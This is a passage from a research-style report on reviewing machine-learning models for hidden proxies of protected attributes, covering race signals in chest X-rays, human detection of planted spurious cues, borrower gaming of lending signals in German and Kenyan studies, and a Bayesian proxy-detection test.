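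The cue had no particular location either. When the researchers divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares, a single square was usually almost as good as the whole image for predicting race. Heat maps explain a model's output by colouring the parts of an image that most influenced it. When the researchers covered those parts, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

### Why a radiologist can't check by looking

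In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether specialists could do the same. They showed 480 chest X-rays from the Boston dataset to three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience in chest imaging, and asked for each patient's sex, age and race. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race.

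Yang and colleagues also examined the internal values of an AI model that diagnoses disease. Its developers hadn't given it patients' race, but those values predicted which patients were Black with an AUC of 0.78.

Suppose a hospital uses a number from such a model, labelled "heart enlargement", to decide who gets a follow-up appointment. A radiologist could look through the high-scoring X-rays and confirm that the hearts are large. But if Black patients got lower scores than white patients with equally large hearts, the radiologist couldn't see it. A heat map centred on the heart wouldn't rule this out, because that part of the image probably contains information about race too.

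The radiologists had no practice at guessing race and no feedback, so people might still be able to learn to do it. Pairs of images that isolate the cue might help, as they did in the mugshot study, but they would be hard to make because the cue survives even in images that specialists can't recognise as X-rays.

The question is practical for hospitals because the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 671 AI devices for radiology by May 2024, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

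### Where the signal lies

Later research has identified parts of the cue. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, traced some of it to the way staff take the X-ray. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe technical factors, such as the patient's position, as major contributors. Staff usually take the X-ray from behind, but from the front if the patient is too ill to stand. If racial groups differ in how often they get each view, the view is partly a proxy for race.

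Gichoya and colleagues assumed that the Boston and Stanford hospitals imaged patients the same way regardless of race. Lotter's result makes that doubtful. It is also encouraging for reviewers, because a radiologist can see the X-ray view and hospitals often record it.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tried to identify race from a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. Sutariya and Petersen write that the counts were enough to identify race, although they contain no shapes. Machine settings and the body both affect these shades, so the result doesn't show which is responsible.

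In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. When they compared racial groups, the tool described differences in how staff had taken the images, not in anatomy. However, it can report only differences that its language model can put into words, and a patient's position is much easier to describe than a faint texture.

The cue also depends on the type of scan, so a reviewer can't assume that what is true of chest X-rays holds for other scans. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* examined heart MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large health study. Networks could distinguish Black from white participants, but mostly from areas outside the heart, and cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced their accuracy almost to chance. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports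 that networks predicted race much less accurately from heart ultrasound, apparently through other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

### Whether removing the signal makes diagnosis fairer

A model that can detect a patient's race doesn't necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. But Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models wrongly classified Black patients as healthy more often than white patients. Gichoya and colleagues suggested that the models' use of race caused such differences.

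Sutariya and Petersen are more cautious. They cite work by Ben Glocker and others in which these differences tended to disappear once the researchers controlled for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Glocker's team also found that models trained to diagnose a single disease contained about as much information on race as a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the diagnostic training added little or no such information.

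Sutariya and Petersen then tried to remove the signal. They trained diagnostic models on whole chest X-rays, on X-rays cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, and on X-rays masked to hide everything except the lungs and a margin around them. The table shows how the models, trained on the Boston data, performed on the Stanford data.

| Image | AUC for predicting race from the model | AUC for diagnosis | Average difference in diagnosis AUC between racial groups |
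|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

The race scores are far lower than those of Gichoya and colleagues because these networks had learned to diagnose disease, and the researchers measured only how much information about race the networks had kept.

Masking removed the most information about race, but it made diagnosis worse and did not reduce the difference between groups. Cropping did better, and Sutariya and Petersen recommend it. The evidence for cropping is weak, though, because on the Boston data it hardly changed the race score and the difference between groups grew slightly. In the heart MRI study, training on cropped images reduced but didn't eliminate the racial bias in how well models outlined the heart.

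Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, suggest looking instead at the threshold for a positive result. A diagnostic model gives each scan a score, and the hospital treats every scan above that threshold as positive. A model can rank sick patients above healthy ones equally well in two groups but give one group higher scores overall. With a shared threshold, that group will have more false positives and fewer missed cases.

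Researchers tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from Boston and Stanford and found no statistically significant racial difference in ranking within either hospital. But the difference in false positive rates between racial groups was significant in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In the typical model, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 unaffected X-rays in Boston and six at Stanford.

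The same pattern appeared in models built on networks trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and even with a network with random settings. A racial shortcut learned in training therefore can't be the whole explanation, and removing such a shortcut might not help much.

The tests could have missed modest differences in ranking, because in Boston a difference in AUC typically had to reach about 0.08 to be statistically significant. Lotfinia and colleagues also didn't test a remedy. The direct remedy would be to set a different threshold for each race, but that requires data on race and, in US lending, would be disparate treatment. Lotter reduced a racial difference in missed diagnoses without needing data on race, by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view.

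### Planting a fault for people to find

Nobody knows everything that reveals race in an X-ray, so it would be difficult to score people's attempts to find these signals. Some researchers have avoided this problem by training a model to rely on a false cue they chose, then checking whether people notice it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people played quality testers at a company selling software that identifies dog breeds. They saw photographs, the model's answers and heat maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. Some models were sound, and others had one of several faults. The table shows the median rating for each of three types of heat map.

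| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background of the photograph | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People were least sure about the model that relied on the background. Most said that its heat maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended it anyway. People rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because of their wrong answers rather than their heat maps.

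A proxy that improves a model's predictions can be hard to catch, because the model may give no wrong answers that would raise suspicion.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether it matters if people know what to look for. They used hand X-rays of the kind doctors use to assess children's bone development, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of dogs. In each set, they added one of three cues to the images of a single category: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty.

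They also confirmed that the models relied on the planted cue. They added the cue to images from other categories and counted how often the model switched its answer to the category paired with the cue. A model counted as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue. This step matters when testing reviewers, because a planted variable isn't a fault if the model doesn't use it.

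For the X-rays, the researchers used computed measures instead of human judges. They compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted cue, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Across four types of heat map, faulty hand X-ray models scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the cue was the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 when it was the blur.

Sound models also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for the tag, although they weren't using it. The heat maps partly highlighted the tag simply because it was there. A reviewer who suspected the tag could easily have rejected a sound model.

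The human part of the study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated dog-breed models on the same scale of 1 to 5. The researchers warned some of them about possible false cues and told the others nothing. Participants saw one of four displays:

- the model's predictions alone
- heat maps
- concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on something a person has chosen to test, such as floppy ears or a tag
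- the training images that had most influenced a prediction

| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without an explanation, people recommended faulty models as readily as sound ones, and a warning didn't help. When people saw heat maps or concept scores, their ratings of faulty models fell to the middle of the scale, even without a warning. Adebayo and colleagues don't count this as success, because people didn't clearly reject the models. It is still better than approval, but a reviewer with only a vague doubt may approve the model anyway.

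Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty models. Their median rating for sound models was also a point lower than that of people without a warning, so general suspicion may explain some of the effect.

The median ratings put limits on how often people rejected models, but calculating exact rates would require the individual ratings. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, people with concept scores and a warning rejected at least half of the faulty models they saw, while people in every other condition rejected at most half. A median of 3 or 4 for sound models means that people wrongly rejected at most half of them.

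### Checking a suspicion and finding a surprise

Explanations such as heat maps are much better for checking a suspected cue than for discovering an unknown one, because the reviewer has to choose what to examine. A heat map can reveal reliance on a hospital tag only if the reviewer looks at a tagged image and the map explains the category linked to the tag. A reviewer who looks only at untagged hand X-rays will see highlighted bones and have little reason for concern.

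Concept scores depend even more on what the reviewer chooses to test. To test for the tag, the reviewer has to think of it and collect images that contain it. A radiologist would more naturally test the wrist and the finger joints. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the joints, they couldn't distinguish the scores of a model that relied on the tag from those of a sound one.

The blur was hard to detect even for someone who suspected it. Heat maps show which parts of an image affect a model's output, but a highlighted background could mean that the model is responding either to the objects in it or to its sharpness. Concept scores also did not reliably detect the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

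Race in chest X-rays is more like the blur than the tag, because it is spread across the image and has no visible form. But reviewers already know to suspect race, so if they have X-rays labelled by race, they can test whether the model's internal values predict it, as Yang and colleagues did. They don't need to find the cue to do this. This wouldn't work for a protected attribute the hospital hasn't recorded, or for a cue nobody has thought to test for.

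### Newer tools that suggest what to look for

Software could help by suggesting cues for reviewers to check. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats each one as a possible concept. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

RadDiff, the tool that compares sets of X-rays, does better on a different test. Shen and colleagues assembled 57 pairs of sets, each with a known difference that radiologists had checked, such as fluid around the lungs in only one set. They then used a language model to judge whether the tool's suggestions matched the known difference, counting a partial match as half.

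| | First suggestion | Best of first five suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All 57 differences | 47% | 68% |
| The 13 hardest | 23% | 31% |

An earlier general-purpose tool scored only 2% on its first suggestion. A reviewer could use RadDiff to compare the scans a model scores high with those it scores low, then test each suggestion with concept scores. That would turn some unknown cues into suspected ones. But radiologists could describe every difference in the test, so the figures are weak evidence of how well RadDiff would find cues they can't see, like race.

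*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes Adebayo and colleagues' pessimism and concludes that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Its evidence is a computed score, which can show that explanations contain information about a cue but not that a person would notice it.

The two results can be reconciled. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four types of heat map were only weakly similar between faulty and sound models, so the fault did affect them. But a reviewer normally has no sound version of the model to compare against.

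Researchers could measure progress more easily if they all used the same planted faults. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), supported by the German credit bureau Schufa, proposed a shared collection of datasets with decoy cues and deliberately faulty models. For proxy discrimination, the collection would need some cues as obvious as a hospital tag and others as diffuse as race in an X-ray. Researchers would need to report a separate hit rate for each kind, because a single average could look acceptable even if reviewers caught all the obvious cues and missed all the diffuse ones.

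## Phone and web-shop data: signals borrowers can change

Lenders and shops now collect many variables from people's phones and browsers, such as the hour at which a customer places an order. Unlike race in a chest X-ray, which nobody can see, a variable like this is easy to understand. A reviewer still has reason to worry that it is a proxy for a protected attribute, or that customers can easily fake it.

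### What a furniture shop learned from its visitors

In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied 270,399 orders placed with a German online furniture seller between October 2015 and December 2016. The orders averaged about €318. The company sends its goods with an invoice and gives customers 14 days to pay, so each order is in effect a short loan. About 1% of orders ended in default, which the researchers defined as the customer ignoring three reminders and the company passing the bill to a debt collector.

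The shop recorded ten things about each customer without having to ask for them:

- the type of device and its operating system
- the customer's route to the site, such as an advertisement or a price comparison page
- whether the customer's settings blocked tracking
- the time of day
- the email provider, and whether the address contained the customer's name or a number
- whether the customer mistyped the email address, or wrote their name and postal address entirely in lower case

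The table shows default rates for some of these traces among customers who had a credit score.

| Trace | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Email address from T-online | 0.51% |
| Email address from Yahoo | 1.96% |
| Apple's iOS | 1.07% |
| Android | 1.79% |
| Order placed at night | 1.97% |
| Typing error in the email address | 5.09% |
| All customers with a credit score | 0.94% |

Combining traces separates customers further. Mac users with a T-online address defaulted 0.36% of the time, and Android users with a Yahoo address 4.30%.

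A model using only the ten traces had an AUC of 0.696, slightly better than the 0.683 of a credit bureau's score. Using both raised the AUC to 0.736, because the two overlap very little, with a correlation of about 0.1. The credit score was a fairly strong benchmark, since German bureaus may use age, gender and past addresses, information whose use US law restricts. The traces worked about as well for customers with no credit score, which supports the argument that alternative data can widen access to credit.

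### Three variables in front of a reviewer

For each phone or web-shop variable, a reviewer could ask whether it correlates with a protected attribute, whether a customer can fake it, and whether it would still predict default if customers faked it.

People get a T-online address only by buying an internet package from the company, whose customers tend to be older and richer. When Berg and colleagues added age, gender, region and details of the order to their model, the weight on T-online fell by nearly a quarter. So some of its predictive value came from those characteristics, probably including age, since older customers defaulted less. That could be enough to make the address a proxy for age, because Prince and Schwarcz's wording is "at least in part". Borrowers who wanted the address just to look creditworthy would have to pay for the package, which hardly anyone would do to buy a sofa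 on invoice. Anyone who did would show that they could afford the package, so the address would probably keep some of its predictive value.

The hour of purchase is much easier to fake. A customer can fill a basket at two in the morning and order after lunch. If night orders predict default because they reveal poor self-control, as Berg and colleagues suggest, a customer who orders later only because of the rule is as risky as before. The hour had little association with age or gender in the study's data. It could still be a proxy for national origin if, for example, immigrants worked more evening shifts and shopped when they got home, but the study didn't test for that.

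Customers who knew that typing errors counted against them could avoid the penalty just by rechecking the screen, without becoming more likely to pay. The variable might also track disability, because people with dyslexia may make more typing errors. A shop is unlikely to have data on which customers have dyslexia, so its reviewer would have to think of the link unprompted.

Berg and colleagues discuss both risks. They found no sign that customers had learned to fake the traces. A model built on orders from the first five months was about as accurate on orders from August to December 2016. This is weak reassurance, because most shoppers presumably didn't know the shop was judging their email address.

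They also argue that most of the predictive power comes from variables that either cost money to change or require thought at every purchase. The second group, which costs nothing to change, is more predictive, with an AUC of 0.672 on its own against 0.610 for the first. The argument therefore depends on customers finding it hard to change their habits. That seems plausible for someone who would have to watch their behaviour all year, but less so for someone who knows the rule and has one order to place.

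The paper reports low correlations between the web shop's data and customers' age, gender and postcode, and advises regulators to monitor models that use such data. Gender had no reliable effect on default, so a variable that only revealed gender would have done little to help the shop predict default. The paper's checks didn't cover ethnicity, religion or disability.

### When faking pays

Whether people will fake a signal depends on what they gain and what it costs them. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between two players. The first player publishes a rule, *f*, which gives every possible description of a person either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The second player, whose true description is *x*, may change it to *x′* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *x′*). The change is worth making if

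*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*) > *c*(*x*, *x′*).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection in these units, so a rejected person looks for the lowest-cost description that the rule would accept, and adopts it if it costs less than 2. The first player aims to judge people correctly by what they were like before they changed anything.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. The lender can approve either those who order in the daytime or those who have a paid email account. At first, either rule would approve 600 of the people who would repay and 50 of those who would default. A loan is worth €100 to each applicant. Daytime ordering costs €1 in inconvenience to fake, and a paid email account costs €400.

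| | Daytime order | Paid email account |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of faking the signal | €1 | €400 |
| Approved before applicants know the rule | 650 | 650 |
| Share of those who default | 8% | 8% |
| Approved once applicants know the rule | 1,000 | 650 |
| Share of those who default | 20% | 8% |

The daytime signal becomes worthless because everyone who lacked it now has a reason to acquire it, so the lender might as well approve everybody. The email signal still works because nobody would spend €400 to gain €100. If the loan were worth €500 to applicants, they would buy the account and that signal would stop working too. A reviewer therefore can't judge whether applicants could game a variable without knowing how much the decision matters to them.

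A decision-maker who knows what faking costs can sometimes allow for it. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their home, which is strongly correlated with success at school. Parents could fill an attic with unread books. Suppose a place is worth €200 to them and a book costs €4. They would buy up to 49 books, since 50 would cost as much as the place is worth. If the school wants families who already owned at least 100 books, it should therefore require 149. This selects the right families, but those who had between 100 and 148 books must now buy more to get a place they already deserved.

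That calculation is easy because every family pays the same price per book. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute near-optimal rules for a broad class of costs like this one. They also proved that no efficient method exists for costs in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

A model that ignores how people react to it can lose much of its accuracy. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes simulations based on one of Hardt and colleagues' experiments. An ordinary model was right 81% of the time when nobody reacted to it, but only about 54% of the time once people did, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that correctly anticipated their reactions was right about 80% of the time under a range of assumptions about how hard it was for people to change their data.

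### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Simulations assume that the lender knows how hard each signal is for borrowers to change, but a real lender would have to find out. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this in Kenya in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. Lending apps that score people by their phone use are common there, and an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. One fraudster had already used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's rule, then taken $30,000 in a day.

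Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they offered payments about the size of a typical loan from a lending app. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use. Most of the experiment took place in 2019 and early 2020, so these measures may be easier or harder for people to change now.

In some weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones, which showed their normal behaviour. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The more people changed a behaviour for a given payment, the easier it must have been to change.

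To turn these responses into costs, the researchers assumed that each further change is harder than the last. They modelled the cost of changing a behaviour by an amount *d* as ½*cd*², where *c* is estimated for each behaviour. Someone who earns *p* per action gains *pd* − ½*cd*², which is highest when *d* = *p*/*c*. So if a payment of one cent per text leads people to send about 29 more texts a week, *c* is 1/29, about 0.035. The table gives some of their estimates, including several from the study's online appendix (2026).

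| Behaviour | Estimated *c*, in cents | Implied change for one cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Number of people who send texts | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of calls, in seconds | 3.1 million | Almost none |
| Percentage of time spent within 500 metres of the study office | 184 billion | Almost none |

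People found it easier to change how many texts they sent than how many calls they made, which cost more. They also changed simple counts more than complicated measures, such as day-to-day variation in texting. Paying for one behaviour could change another. For example, when participants earned money for missed incoming calls, they also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, and the one for texts sent could be far from the true value. But taken together, the responses leave little doubt that people changed what the researchers paid them to change. The tenth of people who were best at this found it at least twice as easy as the tenth who were worst at it.

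### A rule that expects gaming

The researchers then built two kinds of rule for guessing a person's characteristics, such as income or intelligence, from phone use. For the ordinary kind, they used LASSO, a standard method that keeps the few variables that predict best and assumes that behaviour won't change. For the "strategy-robust" kind, they used the measured costs to predict how people would respond to each possible rule, and chose the rule that would be most accurate after people had responded.

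For income, the ordinary rule added 0.63 cents to a person's payment for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The robust rule relied much less on texts. It deducted 0.11 cents for each text sent and 0.12 for each evening text, and added nothing for texts received. It still added 0.54 cents for each call made, because calls are harder to change.

To test the rules, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they were high earners. Some participants saw only this goal. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how their behaviour would affect the payment. The table gives the root mean squared error, a typical difference between the payment people received and the payment their real characteristics entitled them to, averaged over all the goals.

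| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Goal known, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. If a lender switched to the robust rule when it published, error would rise by only 9%. The robust rule was slightly less accurate when people had no reason to game it.

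The 51-cent advantage with the formula shown is statistically reliable, but for income alone the difference could easily be due to chance. The 51-cent figure may also overstate what a lender could expect, since Björkegren and colleagues chose goals partly because the two kinds of rule differed noticeably on them, according to the online appendix. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence.

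If reviewers can only approve or reject variables, they have less precise control over gaming than a robust rule provides. Björkegren and colleagues simulated excluding the variables that were easiest to change. This reduced gaming, but it also discarded useful information and in some cases made predictions worse. For example, the average charge level of a person's battery was one of the best predictors in their data, but it was also easy to change. Giving such a variable less weight may be better than banning it.

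### Forecasting what people will fake

Paying hundreds of people to change their behaviour is slow and expensive, so a reviewer would normally have to guess how people would respond. Björkegren and colleagues tested how accurate such guesses are by surveying 158 online workers and 13 experts in fields such as development economics and machine learning. Each participant predicted how a typical Kenyan would respond to a payment for each of 18 behaviours, with rewards for accuracy.

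The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs and varied far less. Among seven behaviours used in the rules for income and intelligence, the highest measured cost was about 100 times the lowest, while the highest forecast was about 1.5 times the lowest. The averaging method may explain part of this difference, since it gave great weight to anyone who predicted no change.

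In the experiment, paying people for longer average calls had almost no effect, although one online worker reasoned that people would ring a friend and leave the line open all day if the payment per second exceeded the price. A careful reviewer might make the same kind of argument.

Even poor forecasts can be useful. In a simulation of the income rule, using the survey's cost estimates instead of the measured costs still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement over the ordinary rule. For the intelligence rule, the survey's estimates made no real difference.

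The published results combine the experts with the online workers, so they don't show whether expertise helped. None of the respondents was judging variables for a lender. But the study had measured costs to check the forecasts against, and reviewers of proxies rarely have such a benchmark.

### Hard to fake, but unequal between groups

A reviewer may be good at judging whether people can fake a variable but bad at judging whether it is a proxy, because the two tasks require different knowledge. To judge whether people can fake a variable, a reviewer needs to know what a text message costs, how long a habit takes to change, and how much an applicant stands to gain. A lender can learn these things without knowing anybody's race or religion. To judge whether the variable is a proxy, the reviewer needs to know about groups, such as which people use T-online or shop at night.

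Preventing gaming can also conflict with avoiding discrimination. To someone worried only about gaming, age and national origin are almost perfect signals, because nobody can change them. Variables that take years or a lot of money to change often differ between groups for much the same reason.

Suppose half the applicants in the earlier example are over 50. Of these 500 people, 450 have the paid email account, compared with 200 of the 500 younger applicants. Daytime ordering is equally common in both groups. A reviewer who considers only how easily applicants could game each variable would choose the email account. The lender would then approve 90% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones, so the younger group's approval rate would be 44% of the older group's, well below the 80% threshold in the four-fifths rule. Checking only for differences between age groups would lead the reviewer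 to choose daytime ordering instead, but it would stop being a useful signal as soon as applicants heard about it and changed when they ordered.

The German shop faced a similar choice. Before October 2015, it accepted some customers without credit scores using an "address score", based on how reliably people in their area paid their debts. An address is hard to fake when the customer needs a wardrobe delivered there, but neighbourhood is also the best-known proxy. The shop then switched to the digital traces, replacing a variable that customers could hardly change with several that they could change for free. It still accepted about 10% of customers without credit scores, and the default rate among those accepted fell from 11.7% to 6.4%. Berg and colleagues describe the new system as less discriminatory because credit no longer depended solely on where a person lived. They may be right,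 but they didn't compare ethnic groups before and after the switch.

The credit experience ratio shows the same conflict. Borrowers cannot quickly lengthen their credit history or change their date of birth, so a reviewer looking for gameable signals would probably approve the ratio, even though it gives low scores to recent immigrants.

A robust rule could unintentionally make this problem worse, because it tends to move weight from variables that are easy to change to variables that are hard to change. Björkegren and colleagues designed their rule for accuracy, not equal treatment. Phone records can reveal group membership, and an earlier version of the team's paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), cites studies that used such records to predict gender.

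Signals that are easy to change aren't necessarily neutral either. In the Kenyan experiment, people who described themselves as skilled with technology found it about 9% easier to change their behaviour. The difference was small, but everyone who saw the formula got the same explanation of it. Outside an experiment, some people would hear about a lender's rule long before others. If younger applicants learned it first, a signal that was once equally common at every age would begin to favour them, and a reviewer who had checked it before launch would have found nothing wrong.

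## Statistical tests of a proposed variable

When a bank checks whether a proposed variable correlates with a protected attribute, it gets one figure for all its applicants. That figure can be low even if the variable reveals the attribute almost perfectly for a few of them. In November 2026 Sharma published a test meant to detect such variables. Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

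The test looks for the range of values where members of a group are most concentrated. If the variable has categories, such as occupations, each category is a range. If it is a number, such as income, the analyst can sort the applicants and divide them into, say, ten equal parts. The test flags the variable if the share of group members in any range is at least

*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and *B* is the strength of evidence required. A *B* of 19 means that the range must be at least 19 times as common among members as among everyone else.

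The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If 20% of applicants belong to the group, the odds that a given applicant does are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Evidence of strength 19 raises those odds to 0.25 × 19 = 4.75, which is a probability of 4.75/5.75, or 0.826. The test therefore flags a variable if at least 82.6% of the people in some range belong to the group.

Suppose there are 10,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 belong to the group. A hundred applicants once worked for a particular employer, and 85 of them belong to the group. The share is 85%, so the test flags the variable. Its correlation with the group is only about 0.16, because the other 1,915 members never worked there.

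A lender that refused those 100 people and accepted everyone else would approve 95.8% of the group and 99.8% of other applicants. These rates easily pass the four-fifths rule, although 85 of the 100 people refused belong to the group.

However, a hundred people is a small sample, and Sharma recommends comparing a cautious lower estimate of the share with the threshold. Here that estimate is about 78%, so the variable would pass. With ten times as many applicants in the same proportions, the estimate would be about 83%, and the test would flag the variable.

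A simpler rule would flag any range in which 95% of people belong to the group. This rule also requires evidence of strength 19 for a group that makes up half the applicants, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so it would hardly ever catch a proxy for a small minority. Sharma's formula requires the same strength for every group.

### What averages miss

Sharma compared the test with five common measures of association on artificial data for 10,000 people, 20% of whom belonged to a group. In one variable, the share of members rose steadily with the value. In another, members were concentrated in a narrow range near the middle. A third had a rare value, held by 1% of people, most of them members. The table shows average results when each variable had a strength of 40, about twice what the test required.

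| Measure | Steady rise | Pocket in the middle | Rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share of members in any range (Sharma's test) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Correlation | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Distance correlation, which also detects curved relationships | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about membership | 0.263 | 0.126 | 0.012 |
| Cramér's V, a measure of association between categories | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
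| AUC | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

All three variables exceed the test's threshold of 0.826. Correlation misses the pocket because people with high values and people with low values are equally unlikely to be members. The rare value barely affects any average because so few people have it.

The comparison somewhat favours Sharma's test, because Sharma built each artificial proxy by setting the share of members in its most revealing range, the same quantity the test measures. The test tends to miss borderline cases. When the true strength was exactly 19, the average scores were 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74, all below the threshold.

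In the 1994 census extract, again with *B* at 19, the test flagged 16 values. "Husband" revealed men and "wife" revealed women, as Weerts and colleagues had already found. Work in private households revealed women, who held 94% of those 242 jobs, although its correlation with sex was only 0.09. The other 13 values were native countries, such as Haiti for Black people and the Philippines for people in the census category "Asian or Pacific Islander".

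Most people reading the list would have suspected nearly all of these values. The census results show that the test's results match common sense, but they provide little evidence that it finds proxies a careful reader would miss.

### How much evidence to require

Sharma uses 19 only as an illustration and leaves the choice of *B* to each organisation. That choice can decide whether a proxy passes the test. Area N, the invented neighbourhood that predicted default only through group membership, contained 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so its strength is four. The low credit score, which 60% of A and 30% of B had, has a strength of two. With *B* at 19, both would pass the test.

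If *B* is three, the threshold for a group that makes up half the applicants is 75%. The test would flag area N, where 80% of residents belong to A, and pass the credit score, because 67% of low scorers belong to A. But the test distinguishes the two variables only because the invented credit score happens to differ less between the groups than area does.

Redlining is harder to catch with this test. Almost all Black residents lived in D areas, but so did about half the white residents of major cities. The D grade therefore had a strength of only about two and would have passed even with a *B* of three. The test might still have flagged the grades if the analyst had also run it for white residents, because a better grade was strong evidence that someone wasn't Black.

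For very small groups, the test can flag a value as a proxy even when most people with that value are outside the group. In the census extract, "other" races made up 0.8% of the population, so the threshold was 13.7%. The test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for that category, although only about 20% of people born there belonged to it. A reviewer who sees the word "proxy" on a report could easily misread this result.

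An organisation can set two thresholds for *B* and sort variables into low, medium and high risk, much as a bank does with its coloured lists. The colours then have a consistent meaning across groups, but somebody still has to choose the thresholds.

### Testing with estimated groups

The estimates of race that most lenders rely on make concentrations look weaker than they are. Suppose half the applicants belong to a group, and the estimates give members a 90% chance of belonging and everyone else 10%. If 95% of the applicants in a range belong to the group, the estimated share will be only 86%. Sharma's solution is to lower the threshold, in this case from 95% to 86%.

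That correction assumes that the errors in the estimates are unrelated to the variable under test. This assumption is false for postcode, because the estimates use people's addresses. The lender in the earlier example estimates the probability of membership in A from area alone, at 80% for residents of N and 20% for everyone else. The average estimate is 68% for members of A and 32% for members of B, so the correction lowers the threshold from 95% to 66%.

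But the estimated share for N is still 80%, because the estimates came from the area. The test flags area N, although the true share is well below 95%. A lender might welcome the flag, but it would be a mistake by the test's own standard.

For attributes that lenders can't even estimate, such as religion, they can't run the test at all.

### Two variables that pass and a combination that doesn't

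The test examines one variable at a time, so it can miss a complex proxy. Suppose 100 of a lender's 1,000 applicants are recent immigrants. The table shows how many there are at each combination of age and length of credit history.

| | History under 5 years | Longer history | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 30 of 350 (9%) | 0 of 50 | 30 of 400 (8%) |
| 35 or over | 70 of 80 (88%) | 0 of 520 | 70 of 600 (12%) |
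| All | 100 of 430 (23%) | 0 of 570 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

With *B* at 19, the threshold is 68%. No age range or short credit history comes near it, so both variables pass. But seven in eight of the older applicants with short histories are recent immigrants, and a model that can combine variables can pick them out using only these two.

The credit experience ratio puts this combination in a single column, so it is easier to test than its two inputs. If the lender knew who had recently immigrated, it might find them concentrated at the bottom of the scale. The lender would need to use narrow ranges, though, because a 19-year-old with a first credit card also scores close to zero.

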